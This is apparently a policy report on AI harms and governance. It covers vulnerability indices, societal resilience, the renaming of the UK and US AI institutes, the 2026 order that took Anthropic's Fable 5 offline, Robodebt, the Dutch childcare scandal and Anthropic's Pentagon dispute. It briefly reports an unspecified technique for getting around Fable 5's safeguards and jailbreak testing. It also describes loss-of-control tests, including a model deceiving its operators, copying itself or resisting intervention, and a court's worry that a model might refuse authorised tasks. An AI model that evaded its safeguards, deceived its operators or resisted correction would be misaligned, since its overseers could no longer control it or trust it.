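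| Subject | Countries with a framework, out of 135 | Countries that had also begun to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 55 | 24 |
| Children's rights | 55 | 27 |
| Misinformation and violence that AI makes easier | 49 | 29 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that governments treat AI safety as a technical problem and neglect human harms. The numbers partly support this. Nine of the countries that newly gained a safety framework got it through a single law, the EU's AI Act, so the count overstates how many governments separately decided to adopt one. The technical and human categories also overlap, because a more reliable diagnostic system protects patients. And some countries prosecute online abuse under general criminal law, which the researchers counted only if authorities had applied it to AI.

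The evidence on implementation is more worrying. Where a country had a framework on a subject, the researchers found signs that the government was carrying it out in 55% of cases, and in 45% in developing countries. The most common activity was a training course or workshop, which 70 countries had held. Only 28 had an independent oversight body. A non-binding principle of fairness does little for a woman who loses her benefits because of a faulty model, and 78% of the frameworks in developing countries were non-binding, compared with 42% in developed ones.

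In some countries, the government that should reduce people's vulnerability to AI harm is also a source of it. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of government misuse in 35 of the 135 countries, and more than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. The list includes Canada, Germany and the Netherlands as well as Belarus and Myanmar. It records whether a case exists, not how many people it affected, so it can't be used to rank governments by the harm they do. The researchers acknowledge that open countries may appear on the list because misuse is easier to discover there. The true number is probably higher.

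The index measures formal protections and some signs of action, but it doesn't count victims, so the 20% in the worked example can't be derived from a score of 27. A country with few AI laws whose public services hardly use AI might suffer less harm than a country with excellent laws that uses AI everywhere.

### Can resilience stand in for limits on models?

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues for building it. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the damage AI does, taking as given which capabilities developers build and how these spread. It divides the path to harm into use, initial harm and impact. At the clinic, the use is the gang's request to the model, the initial harm is the locked software, and the impact is nine days without safe treatment. A technician can prevent the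 initial harm by repairing the flaw beforehand. Paper records and a reserve of insulin reduce the impact even if the attack succeeds.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) summarise the main reason for this approach in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. Training a model of any given ability becomes cheaper over time, so more organisations can build one, and some will release theirs without safeguards. Limits on the leading companies therefore protect people only temporarily.

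*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* presents adaptation as an addition to controlling what models can do. Some people could take the argument further and claim that a well-prepared society can safely let developers release powerful models freely, but the paper does not claim this.

Critics of the stronger claim reply that resilience in rich countries cannot protect poorer ones. Many defences depend on things that take decades to build, such as a working health system, a supply of engineers, or a government that people trust in an emergency. But a model released in California can reach a country at war within hours. In the worked example, a government that considered only its own well-prepared population would count 2,000 people at risk each year and miss 20,000 elsewhere.

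This seems right as an argument against careless release, but it is too pessimistic if it means that resilience cannot work in poor countries at all. Some defences are easy to copy, including software updates and a rule that hospitals keep offline records. A government can buy others from abroad, though it then depends on a foreign supplier. "Poorer countries" is also a very broad group. Advice for the Democratic Republic of Congo might make little sense in India, which has many software engineers.

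Poorer places may sometimes be less exposed to AI harm. A clinic that keeps all its records on paper cannot lose them to ransomware. Clinics lose that advantage as they adopt digital records and AI tools, and they may adopt them faster than they can learn to defend them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published by the UK government, treats resilience as one of several layers of protection, so that people do not depend on any single safeguard. Its examples of resilience include screening orders for synthetic DNA, planning responses to cyberattacks, and teaching people to recognise false content. It warns that current efforts are uneven and largely untested, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. This counts against replacing limits on models with resilience measures, since a government would give up one protection for another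 that may not work.

It is usually better to combine safeguards in AI models with preparation for harm. The safeguards give countries that cannot prepare quickly more time, and preparation protects people after the safeguards fail. For hazards that would overwhelm everyone, however, preparation cannot make up for a failure to stop them at the source.

### Records of place, victim and cause

UNDP could show that disasters were unusually deadly in Africa only because someone had recorded where they happened and who died. A similar record for AI would settle much of the argument about local harms. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collective runs, is a start. According to Adams and colleagues, the number of incidents reported in it rose 46% in 2025. This increase in reports doesn't establish how many people were harmed, whether AI was becoming more dangerous, or how many harms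 went unreported because the victims had no way to report them.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of local conditions, an incident record would need at least:

- the place, the number of victims and how badly they suffered, including people outside the organisation that came under attack;
- the model involved, and whether the attacker could have managed without it;
- the defences in place at the time, and how long recovery took;
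- attacks that failed, since a list of successes alone would hide the defences that worked.

With such records, a researcher could compare hospitals that faced the same attack. If the hospitals without backups had ten times as many injured patients as those with them, vulnerability would explain much of the harm. If the numbers were about equal, the case for acting on the model would be stronger. The researcher could also check whether attacks declined after a developer added a safeguard or the gangs moved to another model. Because attackers choose their targets, the fairest comparisons would come from malicious software that spreads by itself.

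The researcher would also need a measure of vulnerability that did not depend on the outcome. Gandhi and colleagues propose one for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological threats. Their framework uses one set of indicators for background conditions such as poverty and reliance on digital services, another for the immediate ability to cope, and a third for longer-term preparation. For a cyberattack, the second set might include how quickly organisations install security updates, and the third how many security specialists the country is training.

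They tried the framework on Australia using public data. They identified some possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles, but could not say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no defined standard and no comparable scores for other countries. They found no cybersecurity index with usable detail. If data are this limited for Australia, they are probably worse for most of the countries where vulnerability is greatest. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents and to what companies contribute.

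Incident records cannot settle the matter for the overwhelming hazards, because none has occurred and even one would be unacceptable. Governments and developers have to rely instead on tests of what models can do, studies of near misses, and expert judgement.

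## What national-security framing does to the agenda

Governments run some of the most important tests of AI models through their safety or security institutes, so it matters which harms those institutes look for. National-security framing means treating AI mainly as a matter of threats to the state and rivalry between states. Critics such as Timnit Gebru worry that this framing draws attention away from harms like discrimination. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their institutes and restated their purposes. In June 2026 the US government's use of national-security powers led a company to take a commercial AI model offline. These cases offer a partial test of that worry.

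### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, who doubted that human security added anything to human rights, had earlier developed securitisation theory with Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. As Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, summarise it, security is a status that people successfully claim for an issue rather than an objective condition. The process has five parts:

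- Speaker: somebody with authority, such as a minister or a general, makes the claim.
- Claimed threat: the speaker presents a danger as existential, or close to it.
- Referent object: the speaker names what must survive, such as the state.
- Audience: the people whose agreement the speaker needs accept the claim. If they reject it, the attempt fails.
- Exceptional measure: the speaker gains permission for something that ordinary politics would not allow, such as skipping a normal review.

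Securitisation theory applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones, so a minister can securitise a real epidemic. Here it helps distinguish officials who only talk about security from those who act outside the normal rules.

| Part | Renaming of the UK institute, February 2025 | Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Peter Kyle, technology secretary | Howard Lutnick, US commerce secretary |
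| Claimed threat | AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse | Use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries |
| Referent object | Britain's national security and its citizens | US national security |
| Audience | The Munich Security Conference, then Parliament | Anthropic, in a letter that reporters later saw |
| Exceptional measure | None | An immediate ban on access by foreign nationals without a licence |

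The British case barely qualifies as securitisation. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", language ministers don't usually use to introduce an existential threat. Ten days later he reported the change to Parliament in an ordinary written statement, reproduced in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Still, an institute can give less attention to some harms without anybody declaring an emergency.

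### Two institutes change their missions

When Britain founded its institute in November 2023, the mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government expected it to start with four kinds of test:

- Dual-use capabilities: how much a model could help somebody attack computers, acquire weapons or spread disinformation.
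- Societal impacts: psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased output, discrimination and damage to democracy.
- Safety and security of the system: how easily somebody could defeat its safeguards.
- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or resist human intervention.

The tests of societal impacts would have covered much of what advocates of human security want. The government also considered supporting a process for the public to report harm from AI, and an international panel of experts to help assess risks.

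The US institute also had a wide scope. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes it as covering risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. The institute was part of NIST, the US standards agency. One of its strategy's two principles was that beneficial AI depends on AI safety.

The announcements of 2025 changed these missions as follows.

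| | UK: AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute, February 2025 | US: AI Safety Institute becomes Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech, as areas of focus | Any mention of public safety or individual rights |
| Kept | Tests for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons; attention to risks from the models themselves | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; work on voluntary standards; its place inside NIST |
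| Added | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; a stronger emphasis on work with defence scientists | Assessments of adversaries' AI and of international competition; opposition to foreign rules that burden American technology |

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* paper gives this some support. It shows that the 2023 summit already planned to focus on misuse and loss of control, and it points to other forums working on other harms. The topics the government listed for testing in 2023 did not include freedom of speech, but they did include bias, so the government either dropped its planned work on bias or had never done much of it.

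Kyle (2025) gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee. He wrote that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He also wrote that his department was addressing bias in other ways, such as through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination. That division of labour is reasonable, but supporting fairness projects is different from testing a frontier model for bias before its release.

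UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes a critic who was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the institute's scope. He welcomed fast action on criminal misuse but feared that a whole range of harms to people would go unaddressed.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, made a different complaint. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier models. These models have security flaws, and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the institute would investigate, but warned that superficial checks could clear these systems before they were ready. She wanted the evaluators insulated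 from industry partnerships.

Khlaaf fears that the security label will lead to poor security, an objection that a defence minister could share. She also had some reason to raise concerns about the institute's independence, because the government announced the new name in the same press release as a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute evaluates.

The American change went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but most of the tasks he gave the renamed body, CAISI, concern national security. It would make voluntary testing agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, so people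 who worry about human extinction may have lost influence along with people who worry about discrimination.

Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. MacKenzie's page is right that the tests for dangerous abilities continue, but Carvao's reading fits the new tasks better. If the clinic's country tried to regulate the model that criminals had used in the attack, the American body that tests such models would have instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

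In its mission statement, the AI Security Institute says it exists to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". This phrase could include discrimination, or it could mean only weapons and hacking.

### Rights and privacy in official vocabulary

Guo and Zhang looked for patterns across a wider set of official texts from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. The texts included the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The researchers turned each jurisdiction's texts into a network of terms. Two terms are linked if they appear within about 15 words of each other much more often than chance would predict. The measure is called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

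NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of 15-word stretches that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The result is 0 if the terms are unrelated and 1 if they only appear together. Suppose "safety" appears in 10% of the stretches, "health" in 5%, and both in 2%. If the terms were unrelated, both would appear in 0.5%, so the pair is four times as common as expected. The NPMI is ln 4 ÷ −ln 0.02, or about 0.35. Guo and Zhang removed links with low scores but kept some frequent links for basic terms such as "AI" and "safety".

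They then calculated each term's degree centrality, which is the share of the other terms it is linked to.

| Jurisdiction | Most connected terms (degree centrality) | Terms most closely tied to "safety" (NPMI) |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High risk (0.367), AI system (0.327), right (0.306), fundamental rights (0.306) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) |
| US | Risk (0.388), AI (0.367), right (0.367), privacy (0.347) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) |
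| China | Safety or security (0.286), AI (0.245), model (0.225) | Stability (0.242), testing (0.226), rights or interests (0.225) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China use the same words for different things. The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as social infrastructure that the state must keep stable. Guo and Zhang think international coordination fails partly because negotiators who agree on "safety" mean different things by it.

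Rights and privacy are near the centre of the American network, and national security is not among its five most connected terms. This counts against the idea that governments have narrowed AI policy to threats against the state.

The study pools three years of texts, so it cannot show what changed in 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January of that year, so the American network may largely describe a policy that has ended. The differences are also small. If each network has 50 terms, which would fit the published values, "risk" is linked to 19 other terms and "privacy" to 17. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so counting it does not show whether a text is about protecting people or the state.

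### Race language as an argument against rules

Talk of rivalry can also affect whether governments make rules at all. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. When the US Congress considered a ten-year ban on AI laws made by individual states, which did not pass, supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030.

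Abiri grants that countries are rivals and asks whether deregulation would help them win. He argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- The lead lasts. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules seriously slow innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and compares them with environmental standards for cars.
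- Moving faster makes the country safer overall. He replies that weaker rules leave it more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation now, to biological weapons later, and eventually to systems that nobody can control.

Abiri's evidence on the first assumption is weaker than he suggests. A gap in test scores is not the same as a gap in military power, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if the leader's AI helps build the next model. The comparison with cars is also loose, since regulators could measure exhaust fumes fairly easily. His reply to the third assumption is stronger. If abilities spread quickly, a country that drops its safeguards will soon face other people with the same abilities. CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation clearly fits the pattern he describes.

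But a year after giving CAISI that task, Lutnick used national security to justify one of the most severe restrictions any government had placed on an AI company.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and repairing software flaws.

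Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get around Fable's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to a request for feedback, according to a person familiar with the discussions. Officials said they spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

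Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including foreign nationals on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people.

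Reporters who saw the letter described its reasons differently. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, says Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, from Bloomberg, says he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if he named a danger but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

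The process was unusual. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*). An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the law covers models used remotely, because the company does not send the model itself abroad. Senior officials from several parts of the government discussed the matter beforehand, but S&P Global (2026) reports no formal interagency review. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee that none was required.

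More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable the next day.

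DW reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that they should do so through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, likewise saw the episode as evidence that the United States lacked a consistent framework for regulating AI. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a few approved partners, and OpenAI said such a process should not become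 the default. This fits Abiri's argument better than it first appears, because a government that avoids ordinary rules for releasing models will have to improvise when a release alarms it.

### Which people did the order protect?

Anthropic's tests suggest that the technique did not give criminals the full hacking ability of Mythos 5. If it had, the order might have protected hospital patients and bank customers in many countries. Eight other models, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Another of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, so Chinese military intelligence would have gained little from using Fable for that task.

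Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, though, and tested only what was in Amazon's report. Officials may have worried about what else the technique could unlock. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but a published assessment by CAISI would be better evidence.

The order's wording shows its purpose more clearly. A technician trying to repair the records software at the invented clinic would have needed a licence, but an American criminal planning to attack an American hospital did not. A rule designed to protect patients would have depended much more on what people were doing with the model than on their nationality. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to repair software, and American organisations regained access before Anthropic's international partners.

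The new classifier, by contrast, applies to Fable's users everywhere. If it prevents attacks, it protects the clinic as well as the Pentagon. Officials who think only about their own state can therefore still protect foreigners when their actions lead to a safer model.

Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national-security blacklist. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, which would be odd if the government only wanted to punish the company.

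### What security bodies can do for people

Supporters of a security focus can reply that many threats to states, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, also injure people. Britain also added fraud and child sexual abuse to its institute's work, though these hardly threaten the state. In UNDP's terms, they are threats to economic and personal security. The British idea of "security" is therefore partly a narrow version of human security, covering crime and violence but not discrimination.

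Security bodies also have practical advantages. Testing whether a model could help somebody make a chemical weapon requires knowing how to make one, and publishing the full test could help someone trying to do so. The UK government argued in 2023 that only governments could run evaluations on national-security issues, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Companies also give these bodies access that most researchers lack. The UK institute was among the organisations that together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Such testing is also useful to the public, including patients whose hospitals depend on computers.

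These advantages matter much less for other harms. An evaluator doesn't need secret knowledge to check whether a model marks down job applicants with foreign names. But checking before release requires early access to the model, which the institute already has. It could probably add such tests with fairly little extra work, while an outside group would first have to persuade the developer to give it access.

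Secrecy can also harm people outside the country. In 2023 the UK government planned to share results, when it could do so safely, with other countries where companies would deploy the models. In 2025 Kyle spoke of protecting "our citizens – and those of our allies". The clinic's patients may belong to neither group, and their government can't prepare for abilities that nobody has told it about.

### Telling displacement from addition

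More work on security is a problem for other work only if it takes away money, staff or access. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, of whom 20 study harms such as discrimination, and nobody else in the government does so. After a change of mission it grows to 150, or nearly that. These are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Security staff | Staff on other harms at the institute | Staff on other harms elsewhere in government |
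|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 130 | 20 | 0 |
| Transfer | 130 | 5 | 15 |
| Displacement | 130 | 5 | 0 |

With addition, the share of the institute's staff who work on other harms falls from 20% to about 13%, although nobody has stopped working on them. A critic who looked only at shares would wrongly call this displacement. With a transfer, the number of people working on these harms stays at 20, but the 15 who moved may have lost access to unreleased models. Kyle described a transfer, but a researcher would need budgets and staff numbers for the whole department as well as the institute to check whether he was right.

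The researcher would also need a list of published evaluations by type of harm, covering several years before and after the change. If tests for bias had already stopped in 2024, the new name could not be the cause. Security bodies keep some results secret, so a simple count would understate that part of their work. A comparison with a country whose institute kept "safety" in its name could help separate the effect of the new framing from ordinary budget cuts.

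The British and American announcements show that both governments narrowed their stated aims, but not that work on other harms then fell. Neither announcement gave a budget or staff figure for any type of harm. The UK institute could largely resolve the question for Britain by publishing its yearly staff numbers and evaluations under the four headings it used in 2023.

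## When governments are the source of harm

Governments also use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit or whom the police watch. Anyone who wants governments to be the main duty-bearers has to address cases in which governments harm the people they are supposed to protect. Two of the best-documented cases come from welfare offices in Australia and the Netherlands. Neither system resembled a frontier model. The Australian one did simple arithmetic, and the Dutch one gave applications a risk score.

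### Australia's Robodebt scheme

The Australian government launched Robodebt in mid-2015 to find welfare fraud and recover overpayments. The system compared the income people had reported with tax office data, using a method called income averaging (The New Daily, 2023). Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax data gave totals over longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided the total by the number of fortnights and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

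Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income for the other half. Her income over the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system treats her as having hidden A$1,000 every fortnight she was on benefits. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

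*Accountability and justice*, a Senate inquiry report, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. It pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later statement by Australia's Prime Minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 but doesn't explain the higher figure. Officials were supposed to exempt some vulnerable people or give them more help, but the markers identifying these people in their files often lapsed, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

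The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia points out that by then oversight agencies had held several inquiries and members of an appeals tribunal had repeatedly rejected averaging. Each of those rulings settled only one person's debt. It took a Federal Court case in late 2019 to establish that the scheme was unlawful.

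The Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, reported in July 2023. It heard 115 witnesses over 46 days and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for civil or criminal action.

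In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the compensation at A$112 million. That would average about A$294 for each of the 381,000 people the government had pursued. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval. The scheme also made no financial sense. It was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but it cost government agencies A$971 million.

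### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on earlier cases to score applications for risk, and officials examined the riskiest by hand. Applicants without Dutch nationality could receive a higher score. The Dutch data-protection authority later found this discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

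The model only helped choose whom to examine, and much of the damage came from what officials did next. They treated the allowance as all or nothing, so a father who had received €12,000 in a year but couldn't prove that he had paid €300 of his own share might have to repay the full amount. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate fraudsters and refused to let them pay in instalments. Families lost their savings, and some lost their homes.

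By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the government had recognised about 40,000 as victims.

Parents and their lawyers fought the tax administration for years before most politicians took notice. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of more than 200 families, and journalists and two members of parliament then uncovered the extent of the problem. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

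In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers, tax officials, the parliament that had passed the law, and the judges who had upheld it. The cabinet resigned a month later, though an election was already due in March.

Recognised victims can receive at least €30,000, and the state has cancelled many of their debts. Parents with larger losses have to make a further claim, and in 2025 thousands were still waiting for a decision.

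In both countries, a person reading the file could have spotted the mistake. The mistakes were so destructive because claimants had to prove the government wrong, often with payslips or receipts from years earlier. A more accurate model would have reduced the number of victims, but it would not have helped the remaining ones.

### What the national-security exclusions leave out

Lawmakers have since written rules for AI in public services, but they left out much of what governments do in the name of security. Inter Press Service's *AI Governance*, an opinion piece by a researcher at the civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes the exemption for national security and autonomous military drones as the most serious gap in the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe's convention, which otherwise gives governments positive duties to protect people, has similar exclusions, worded differently.

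| | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Does not apply to systems that anyone supplies or uses exclusively for this purpose, including private contractors | A government may choose not to apply it, but must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions |
| Defence | Does not apply to systems exclusively for military or defence purposes | Does not apply at all |
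| What stays covered | A military or security system that somebody also uses for civilian purposes or ordinary policing | Ordinary policing, where national security is not at stake |

The word "exclusively" narrows the EU's version, so if an intelligence service lends its face-recognition system to the police for burglary cases, the Act applies to that use.

Other law still applies within the exclusions. The European Convention on Human Rights requires secret surveillance to be necessary, have a basis in law and include safeguards against abuse. A person can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. In war, armies must distinguish civilians from fighters whatever software they use. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020 that EU privacy law limits what governments can order telephone and internet companies to do with customers' data, even for national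 security.

The exclusions remove the duties that would apply before anyone gets hurt, such as testing a system, documenting it and assigning a person to oversee it. Human rights law still applies, but it mostly works after the harm is done, and only if the victim finds out. Governments have reasons for the exclusions. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and published documentation of a weapon could help an enemy defeat it. These are better reasons for keeping information from the public than for having no AI-specific checks, since a parliamentary committee or an inspector with security clearance could review the documents in private.

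Neither exclusion would cover a welfare agency. But Robodebt would probably fall outside the AI Act anyway. It did a great deal of harm using simple division, and the Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules people have written.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. In 2026, the most contested limits on its military's use of a frontier model came from a company's terms of use.

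American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

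The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out each party's reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

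Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

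Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, though some had six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He accused the company of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

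According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman had said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the restrictions would have done little to limit the department in practice, and the quarrel was mainly about who had the right to impose them.

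The department had used two laws for its designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A provision on defence systems that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about foreign attacks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
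| Can an open refusal make a company a supply chain risk? | No. The law concerns adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a system | Yes. A bad motive is not required |
| Anthropic's control over the model | It cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the department has deployed | It trains the model and could in theory supply updates |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished the company for its criticism | The court rejected this claim |
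| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin, as the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. The day after the formal designation, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about the contract and said "we are very close here". Lin accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers, and her order left it free to end its contracts lawfully. She also rejected Anthropic's argument that the president had breached the separation of powers.

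The appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority relied partly on earlier refusals, which Anthropic had since resolved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

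Under the appeals ruling, the department can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the federal government can still buy from Anthropic. The removal was already well advanced. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials expected to finish moving classified work that autumn.

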